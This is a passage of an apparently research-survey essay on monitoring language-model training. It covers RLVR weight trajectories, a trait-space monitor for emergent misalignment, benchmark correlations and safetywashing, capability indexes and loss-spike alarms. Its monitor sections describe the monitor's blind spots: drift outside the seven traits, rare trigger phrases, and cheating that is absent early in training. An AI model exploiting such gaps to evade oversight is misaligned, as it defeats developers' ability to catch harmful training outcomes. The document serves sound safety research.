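Other studies compare the update with the original weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning barely rotates the main directions of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning distorts them. But *ISO* (2026) cautions that staying close to the original structure doesn't by itself show that training strongly favors preserving it. Any small enough update leaves the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the original matrix almost unchanged, whatever its direction. Cai and colleagues found that supervised updates were 10 to 100 times larger than reinforcement learning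 updates.

### Is the path a straight line?

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the path that weights take during training. They trained three models with up to 8 billion weights on math problems for 500 steps and saved the weights at every step. For each weight matrix, they found the one direction that best described its displacements from the start. Keeping only the movement along these directions preserved nearly all the gain in accuracy. The position along each direction also rose almost linearly with time, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a straight line explains) above 0.98 for most matrices.

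These figures need to be compared with those for a random walk. Measured from its start, a long random walk follows a quarter of a sine wave along its first component, and a straight line fits that curve with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Wei and colleagues illustrate the variance for only one matrix, where the first component accounts for 81.4% of the variance explained by the top five. For the random walk, that share is 84%.

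The forecasts used only the first 15 to 20% of training, extending the line from there to predict the final weights. They are better evidence because the early steps of a random walk don't reveal its later direction.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After full training | Predicted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

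The line had to predict less improvement than the table suggests. For the smallest model, most of the gain came early, since extending the line only to step 100 already gave 67.8%. Longer forecasts can also fail badly. A line fitted to the first 50 steps of the 8-billion-weight model gave 86.2% at step 400 but 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the untrained model's score. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) disputes the assumption that the path is linear and trains a separate model to predict a curved one, as Wei and colleagues describe.

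*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a line to each weight's values over training. The $R^2$ values clustered near 0.8 under reinforcement learning and near 0.4 under supervised fine-tuning. A weight on a random walk would average about 0.43, so weights look no more linear than chance in the supervised runs, but clearly more linear than chance under reinforcement learning. The result held for models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and for several training algorithms.

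Their explanation starts from how a common algorithm, GRPO, rewards answers. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's answers to a question is correct. GRPO gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, subtracts the average, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected update then points along

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R$$

where $v_R$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the model's correct answers more likely. As $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor in front grows only from 0.5 to 2. If the weights stay close to their starting values, $v_R$ hardly changes, and the path is nearly straight.

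Wang and colleagues add that the reward is noisy because it treats every word of a correct answer as equally good. What the model learns about rare details tends to cancel out, while frequent patterns accumulate. When they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58 or slightly less, depending on the type of noise. Noise therefore contributes, but it closed less than half of the gap to 0.8 in this experiment.

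$v_R$ has an important limitation for safety monitoring because it reflects the correct answers the model already gives. If the model never cheats the checking program at the start, cheating contributes nothing to $v_R$. The updates could turn in a new direction if the model later discovers a way to cheat, and any forecast from the early steps would miss that direction.

### A monitor for emergent misalignment

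Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in models they had trained to write insecure code, which also recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues built a monitor for it in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) and tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

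The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Before fine-tuning, the researchers give the model instructions that call for a trait and others that call for its opposite. The difference between the average hidden states in the two cases, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction $d$. During fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral questions through the model every ten steps and compute its drift along each trait,

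$$\Delta s = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the average hidden state at checkpoint $k$ and $\bar h_0$ the one at the start.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. The researchers measure the true rate by asking the model 72 open-ended questions and having another language model grade the answers. They calibrated the monitor on runs with insecure code, jailbroken answers, bad medical advice and ordinary math, then tested it on risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences.

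In the current version of the paper, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier version reported a miss rate of 2.2%, a false-alarm rate of 2.9% and an AUROC of 0.990. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and all 12 runs that stayed safe used number sequences, so the low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on other harmless data.

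The alarm also gave little advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before that point in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four.

### One axis and seven traits

When Nghiem and colleagues ran PCA on the final drifts of 48 calibration runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance (65.5% in the earlier version). This PCA compares the endpoints of different runs, so it doesn't show that any single run followed a straight path. Some of the concentration also comes from overlap between the trait directions. With random drifts of the same sizes, the first axis explained at most 54.5% of the variance in 95% of draws. That baseline gives each run its own random direction, but runs on the same data probably drift in similar directions, so a baseline that allowed for this would probably be higher.

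The rival monitors used the same runs. The table gives the variant of each with the fewest misses.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait drifts | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the adapter weights, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven principal components of the hidden-state drift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
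| Position on the main trait axis | 19% | 5% |
| Total size of the hidden-state drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The total size of the drift is the most useful trivial baseline. At the same false-alarm rate, it missed about 13 times as many dangerous checkpoints as the trait monitor, so the trait directions add information that drift size alone doesn't provide. In the earlier version, seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humor and formality missed 33% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 37%.

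The seven traits are nevertheless largely redundant on this test. The researchers removed traits one at a time, using only calibration data to choose the order. Honesty, the last trait left, missed only 2.8% by itself, far fewer than the axis with the most variance. The axis with the most variance isn't necessarily the most informative about danger. Two LLaMA runs had almost the same position on that axis, but their misalignment rates were 4% and 29%.

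Even when metrics are redundant on average, monitoring only a few of them can miss dangerous checkpoints. On the calibration data, harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness looked like the safest set of three traits to monitor. On the test data, a monitor that used only these three missed every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint.

In a controlled comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on identical questions about extreme sports, with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. The full monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 2 of 216 safe ones, so it wasn't merely detecting the topic. However, it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints from Qwen, the model with the mildest misalignment.

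### Where the monitor failed

The monitor became much less reliable when conditions moved away from its calibration data. All rows below use the random forest.

| Change in conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 0% | 5.9% |
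| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, calibrated on adapters | 21.7% | 0% |
| Harmful advice absent from the calibration data | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Harmful advice and reckless sports both absent | 68.0% | 0% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

The two 14B models show that a monitor can transfer successfully to one model and fail on another. On Qwen, the transferred monitor ranked checkpoints fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.832, but its predictions never reached the alarm threshold. Even with the best threshold, chosen afterwards using the true labels, it missed 38%. A simpler linear model transferred better to Qwen but still missed 34.5% at the original threshold.

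Longer runs caused the opposite problem, because harmless drift accumulates. An alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints in a longer harmless run. Nghiem and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that also uses the step number, calibrated on an additional long, harmless run. The classifier caught every dangerous checkpoint, and it flagged no safe ones on three models and 2.8% of them on Gemma. But its results were sensitive to the threshold, which was set at 0.5. At 0.6 it missed 26% of LLaMA's dangerous checkpoints, and at 0.4 it flagged 25% of Qwen's safe ones.

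The misaligned starting model was a version of Mistral that already gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time. The drift formula measures change since the start of the run, so it is zero for the first checkpoint, however misaligned that checkpoint is. Recalibration helped only at much higher thresholds for counting a checkpoint as dangerous. With the threshold at 22% misaligned answers, the recalibrated monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. At 15% it flagged every checkpoint, and at 30% it missed every dangerous one.

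### What lies off the axis

A shared axis makes known failures easier to catch. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or subtle misinformation pushes a model in a similar direction, a monitor calibrated on one can detect the others. The monitor needs only a quick pass through the model at each checkpoint.

The same design limits what the monitor can detect. LLaMA's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, and the seven traits span at most seven of them. Any drift at right angles to all seven traits leaves the monitor's inputs at zero. If the drift were in a random direction, the inputs would capture only about $\sqrt{7/4096} \approx 4\%$ of its length, so a large change could look negligible.

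Misalignment can also have more than one low-dimensional description. The earlier version of the paper compared the trait space with a direction that Soligo and colleagues had found in models after harmful fine-tuning. Only 0.34% of that direction's squared length lay within the trait space, about what would be expected by chance. A monitor based on one of these descriptions of emergent misalignment could therefore miss movement along the other.

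The monitor can also miss bad behavior that its questions don't trigger. If a model behaves badly only after a rare trigger phrase, its hidden states on 115 neutral questions may barely change. Adding more trait directions wouldn't help, because the questions don't contain the phrase.

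## Agreement among benchmark and safety scores across finished models

Companies that train frontier models keep most of the weights and nearly all the intermediate checkpoints private, so outsiders can't run PCA on them. But the companies do publish test scores, and a table of these, with one row per released model and one column per benchmark (a standard test), is the best public evidence on whether metrics agree at that scale. PCA works on this table as before, except that each point is a finished model instead of a checkpoint, and release date replaces training time.

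Unlike two checkpoints of one run, GPT-4 and Claude 3 come from separate training runs. Their scores may agree because their developers trained on similar text, used more computing power than before, or worked towards the same tests. Developers also choose which models to release, so runs that went wrong are mostly missing from these comparisons. Agreement across models doesn't imply agreement within a run. If every new model beats the last at both coding and chemistry, the two scores correlate across models, even if the skills appear at different times during each run.

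### One component for 19 models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the first component of such scores *g*, for general intelligence, and it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. The main analysis covers 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explains 90% of the variance in these scores.

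Some of this agreement arises only because later models are better. Release date alone explains 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If it explained 60% of the variance in every benchmark and nothing else connected them, each pair would have a correlation of 0.60, and the first component would still explain 68% of the total variance. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so a good deal of agreement remains among models of the same age. But models released in the same month also differ in size, and smaller models are usually weaker at everything, so training compute may explain part of the remaining agreement.

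Krakauer reports that detrending lowered the mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, but the 0.82 seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, that component's share of the variance is about $(1+4\bar r)/5$, where $\bar r$ is the mean correlation. The 77% share after detrending gives 0.71, as reported, but the 90% share before detrending gives about 0.87, so the drop on the same five benchmarks was probably larger than reported.

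Krakauer used parallel analysis to check that the component was not a product of chance. This method shuffles each column of the table separately, which reassigns each benchmark's scores to random models. A component counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the eigenvalues at the same rank from 10,000 shuffled tables. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, above the threshold of 2.06. Shuffling also removes the time trend, but the first component still passed the test after detrending.

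Krakauer did not retain the second eigenvalue, which was 0.35 against a threshold of 1.48. This is not evidence against a second ability, because with a first eigenvalue of 4.50 the second could not have reached the threshold. The eigenvalues of five standardized benchmarks always add up to 5, which left at most 0.50 for the second.

### What "fall" refers to

The fall in Krakauer's title appears only when the models are split by period.

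| Models included | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |
| All models with complete scores | 93% (22 models) | 90% (19 models) |
| The same, detrended | 81% (22 models) | 77% (19 models) |

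The four-benchmark set leaves out GPQA Diamond. As Krakauer added models one by one in order of release, the first component on this set always explained more than 90% of the variance.

The last period has too few models to show whether the benchmarks agree. With four models, two unrelated benchmarks have an expected squared correlation of 1/3, so four unrelated benchmarks have a participation ratio of about 2. Krakauer's eigenvalues for this period give 1.9. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied here and treats the figure only as descriptive.

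Krakauer puts more weight on the earlier drop from 92% to 77%, and attributes it to developers moving away from a single recipe and starting to specialize, for instance in code or step-by-step reasoning. Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain the drop, because each period lasts only a few months. But a narrower range of ability could produce a similar drop. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a benchmark-specific part, and the general ability has nine times the variance of the specific part. Every pair of benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.90, and the first principal component of five benchmarks accounts for 92% of the variance. In a group of models where the standard deviation of general ability is half as large, the correlation is 0.69 and the share is 75%, even though the models are no more specialized.

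There are signs that this happened. The first period lasted twice as long as the second and included both GPT-4 and the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat. The average score then rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for scores to differ below the maximum. Specialization may also have contributed, but seven models per period are too few to separate the two explanations.

When five benchmarks have equal weights in the first component, removing it leaves residuals that add up to zero for every model, so the mean correlation between them has to be about −1/4. Krakauer found a mean of −0.24 after removing the first component, with seven of the ten correlations negative, and reads this as a sign that gains in one skill come at the expense of another, but the arithmetic alone produces such a number. The positive correlations that remained, +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53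 between GSM8K and HumanEval, are more informative because they may reflect separate clusters for hard reasoning and routine execution.

### Newer and broader tests

The general factor looks weaker across a wider set of benchmarks. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the first component explained 62% of the variance. Only nine models had all six scores, so the smaller sample may account for some of the drop. The correlation between programming and MMLU-Pro scores was only 0.04.

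Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern in a larger analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of office work, computer use and video. The first principal component captured only about half the variance in scores. The analysis filled in missing scores using results from the five most similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

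The second component was borderline significant under parallel analysis. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that require acting over many steps, but relatively poor at vision and advanced math. The top five were all versions of Claude, which explains the paper's title. This fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

Even where one component dominates, it has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Both produce nearly the same table of scores, but only in the contingent case should an ability's score stop rising while the others continue if a developer stops working on it. The same would apply to safety training that a company neglected under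 commercial pressure.

Agreement between benchmarks depends as much on which models are compared as on which tests are used. In another comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category such as math and 0.68 between categories. At a correlation of 0.73, 17 benchmarks are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. But some of these tests cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank GPT-2 below a model released six years later. Rankings can differ more when the tests cover only recent models.

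### Putting every model on one scale

Researchers have used this agreement to make forecasts. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models to estimate how performance grows with compute, which avoided training models of many sizes. It treated each model's performance as a function of a few underlying capabilities, with model families differing only in how efficiently they turned training compute into those capabilities. This made it possible to use smaller models' results to predict abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly, and to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast agent scores, some of which first predict the first principal component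 of benchmark scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each model a single number. Their method solves a practical problem. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new ones too hard for old models, so few models have taken the same tests. The data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

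$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If it is one unit more capable, it scores 73% on a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$ and 95% on one with $\alpha_b = 3$. Adding the same amount to every $C$ and $D$ changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every $\alpha$. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

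For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain 81% of the variance on average. The capability number also predicts the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Release date would be a natural simple baseline, because capability and task length have both risen steadily.

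Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and say that it can't fully describe a model. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of real programming problems and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. The number also depends on which tests the researchers include. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information, so redundant benchmarks pull the scale towards whatever they have in common.

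The team also used the scale to build something close to a monitor, which looks for sudden acceleration in frontier models' progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. On the real data, the estimated speedup in April 2024 was a factor of 1.95, just below the alarm threshold of 2. Combining 38 benchmarks made the measurement more complete, but the alarm can still be calibrated on only one history of frontier models.

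### Safety benchmarks that mostly track capability

If scores for knowledge, math and coding are correlated across models, safety scores may be correlated with them too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They ran PCA on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's position on the first component, which explained 71% of the variance, as its capability score. Then they computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher means safer. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

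| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps with prejudice | −0.37 |
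| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more closely with general capability than two typical capability benchmarks did with each other. Training compute, a trivial baseline, correlated just as closely with these two benchmarks, at 0.82 and 0.83.

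Small changes to a test can greatly change how its scores correlate with capability. The BBQ benchmark also has a version in which each question contains enough information to answer it. This version mostly measures reading comprehension, so its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous version. Ren and colleagues point out that developers have nevertheless reported it as a safety result.

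They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. If two scores were unrelated, their measured correlation across 26 independent models would still fall anywhere between about -0.39 and 0.39 95% of the time, so the three bias benchmarks in the table may have no relation to capability. The actual range is wider because several of the models belong to the same families.

Ren and colleagues also count the two strongly negative correlations as low, which makes sense if the concern is safetywashing. A developer can't pass off a more capable model as less sycophantic if more capable models tend to be more sycophantic. For judging redundancy, though, only the magnitude of the correlation matters. Capability predicts the sycophancy ranking as well at −0.67 as it would at +0.67.

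The Brier score, one of the paper's examples, shows why a metric can work within a model and mislead across models. It is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. Yet their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the score also improves with accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, since accuracy then hardly changes.

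### Real safety gains can follow capability

A reasonable objection to this use of correlations is that greater capability may really make models safer. A model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous medical advice, and one that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. If so, a safety score should rise with capability, and a benchmark that failed to show this would be wrong. Ren and colleagues accept much of this argument, writing that more capable systems are less prone to random accidents, though they can also do more harm if malicious people use them.

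Their stronger claim is that if scaling alone raises a score, a higher score doesn't show that a developer's safety work achieved anything. It may still show that the new model is safer in the way the benchmark measures. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with capability.

The part of a model's benchmark score that can't be predicted from its capability is the useful part for monitoring. A correlation of 0.8 between score and capability leaves 36% of the variance in scores unexplained, so the typical deviation from the predicted score is still 60% as large as the overall spread. If the score is repeatable, a model that scores far below others of equal capability deserves attention, even if the benchmark as a whole looks redundant.

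Correlations across models also don't show changes that affect all the models equally. In the same study, calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models (without the later training stages), but its correlation with accuracy stayed low in both groups. If a new training method made every model equally more deceptive, the correlations in the table above could remain unchanged.

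### Anthropic's capability index and pretraining loss

Companies are now considering such measures as a basis for limits on development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied a month later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve but arguing that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

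The main problem with pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, Kaplan also warned that developers could change the loss by altering the training setup or the evaluation format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The report lists several models with their loss and their score on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

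| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the two metrics disagree, but they do show that a limit on loss alone could miss a gain of more than 20 points. On Epoch AI's public index, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, though Anthropic's points may not be exactly the same size as Epoch's.

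Both indexes use the method of Ho and colleagues, so they assume that one number can rank all models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic's version places internal and external benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have been tested on both internal and external benchmarks, so comparisons between Anthropic's models and others rest on limited overlap. The page also cautions against comparing the internal scores directly with Epoch's public ones. Epoch has since changed its own index to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but the index still assumes a single scale.

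That assumption matters most for a model with unusual strengths. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model can receive a low index score even if it is very capable in its field. A model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, for example, could therefore stay below a limit on general capability. The plan that oaoage describes partly avoids this problem because Anthropic intends to measure not only overall capability but also how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Measuring these separately makes sense even if the measurements have agreed closely in every model so far.

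## Taking a monitor from a small model to a frontier run

To stop a run that is going wrong, developers need warnings during training, because evaluations of the finished model come too late. They already have some, mostly for numerical failures, and for at least one of these failures, experiments on small models correctly predicted what would happen in a larger model. A safety monitor would have to pass similar tests for a harder kind of failure.

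### What developers log

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) published the training logs of six language models, the largest with 375 billion weights. While that model trained, a program checked the loss every 30 minutes. If ten losses in a row were above 0.97 and the highest was above 1.2, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. If the losses met only a looser test, it notified the engineers without restarting the run.

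These thresholds fit one stretch of one run. Late in the first phase of pretraining, the loss averaged 0.88. The team then changed the data mix, and 50,000 steps later the loss stood at 1.01, so an ordinary loss was now above 0.97. The team warns that such thresholds need retuning whenever the loss range shifts. To count spikes across all six models, it used a relative measure instead:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

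Here $y_t$ is the loss, $m_t$ is its recent median, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance from that median. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the noise is bell-shaped. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5. The largest model had 376 spikes by this definition, 222 of them in stretches of training that the team later discarded. The run usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times it went back further, once by 4,217 steps.

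Most developers also log the gradient norm, the length of the gradient. In the K2 run, a rise of one standard deviation over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, while a rise 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. The team suspects the late rise is already part of the spike, in which case the two metrics agree because they measure the same event. *MSign* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models with 5 million to 3 billion weights, where the gradient norm exploded immediately before each spike.

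Averages over the whole network can hide a local problem. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, reports that in a pilot run for a model with 30 billion weights, two layers distributed tokens very unevenly among their experts while the network's average looked normal. The team therefore tracks loss, gradient norms and expert loads by layer or module. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) monitors text and images separately and flags any step where the loss doubles, becomes infinite or moves far from its moving average. *Summer-22B* (2026), on a video model, sets its limits using a scaling theory that predicts a normal range for the size of each layer's weights and updates.

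The response to an alarm can be automatic too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. The training program now detects a spike, goes back a short way and temporarily changes how the router's choices are computed.

### Numerical health and behavior

All these metrics show whether the computation is working, but they give very little information about what the model is learning to do. If a model learned to deceive its users through ordinary gradient steps, we would have no reason to expect any of the alarms above to go off.

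Benchmark scores measure behavior more directly, and they can change independently of the loss. In the K2 Team's model with 3.7 billion weights, scores on the MMLU-Pro and GSM8K tests once fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points without any loss spike. Both had recovered by the next tested checkpoint. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports, by contrast, that declines in benchmark scores usually pointed to a fault in the data and seldom reversed. After a sudden drop, it makes sense to test neighboring checkpoints before rolling back.

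Behavior tests are also much less frequent than loss checks. The K2 Team usually kept a checkpoint for evaluation every 5,000 steps, or about every 170 billion tokens in the first phase, and ran its safety evaluation at the end of development. Testing earlier is possible but awkward, because a half-trained model doesn't yet behave like an assistant. *No Second Run* reports the same problem with capabilities. Its models ranked differently before and after fine-tuning, so the team briefly fine-tuned copies of checkpoints and tested those. A safety test could do the same, although the brief fine-tuning might add or remove the trait being tested for.

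### A failure that small models could reproduce

The best case of successful transfer comes from Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. A transformer decides how much attention token $i$ pays to token $j$ from a score called the attention logit,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers computed from the two tokens. If the logits become very large, nearly all the attention goes to a single token and training fails. Other researchers had encountered this in an image model with 22 billion weights. Wortsman and colleagues produced the same failure in small models simply by raising the learning rate. The remedy from the large model, which normalizes $q$ and $k$, worked in the small ones as well.

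They then recorded the largest logit at step 2,000 in models of several sizes. Every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For a learning rate of 0.01, a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would also exceed 10,000. When they trained that model, its largest logit was close to the predicted value, and the run diverged.

A separate experiment helped explain the threshold. The researchers forced the logits in a network with 10 million weights to chosen sizes. The loss began to worsen when the logits reached about 1,000. At 10,000, it was worse than the loss of a model without attention, which predicts each token from the previous one alone. So the large logits were harmful in themselves, rather than just appearing alongside the failure.

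Trends across model sizes also revealed an unexpected problem. Gradients shrank as models grew, until they were about as small as $\epsilon$, the constant in AdamW's denominator, which is usually $10^{-8}$. When a gradient is the same size as $\epsilon$, the step is half as long as intended. Reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of the model with 4.8 billion weights.

The method worked because a higher learning rate caused the same failure, by the same mechanism, in models small enough to study. Wortsman and colleagues limit their findings to slow divergence, and sudden spikes may well be harder to predict. When the K2 Team trained four of its models on the same text, the number of failures did not carry over from small to large, even though the shape of the loss curve did. The curves were almost identical after dividing each by its final value, but the model with 3.7 billion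 weights needed one rollback, the one with 7 billion needed 43, and the one with 32 billion needed 13. The last two had even received the same examples in the same order.

In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a numerical fault. FlashAttention, the program that most developers use to compute attention, can leave small biased rounding errors in the weights. Over $n$ samples, the biased part grows in proportion to $n$, while random errors grow only as $\sqrt n$. If the bias per sample is one hundredth the size of the random error, the two accumulated errors are equal after 10,000 samples. The bias points in a few fixed directions, so the weight updates become concentrated in those directions, and the monitor is designed to detect this concentration.

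Huang and colleagues rounded numbers more coarsely in a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights to provoke the fault. In one run, the updates departed from normal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while loss and gradient norm were both still falling. This shows that a metric chosen for a known mechanism can reveal a fault well before the usual metrics do, though one run can't establish a typical lead time.

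### An early warning from losses that move together

For most safety concerns, nobody knows the mechanism in advance. In a 2026 preprint, Hennick and Corlouer proposed a more general method, meant to detect new capabilities and unwanted behaviors as they form. They reason that a skill affects many examples at once, so while it is forming, the losses on those examples should begin to fluctuate together, possibly before the average loss falls.

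The method uses a fixed set of $N$ probe examples. At regular intervals, a program computes the model's loss $\ell_i$ on each one. Over a sliding window of $W$ measurements, it then computes the covariance of every pair:

$$C_{ij} = \frac1W\sum_{t}\big(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\big)$$

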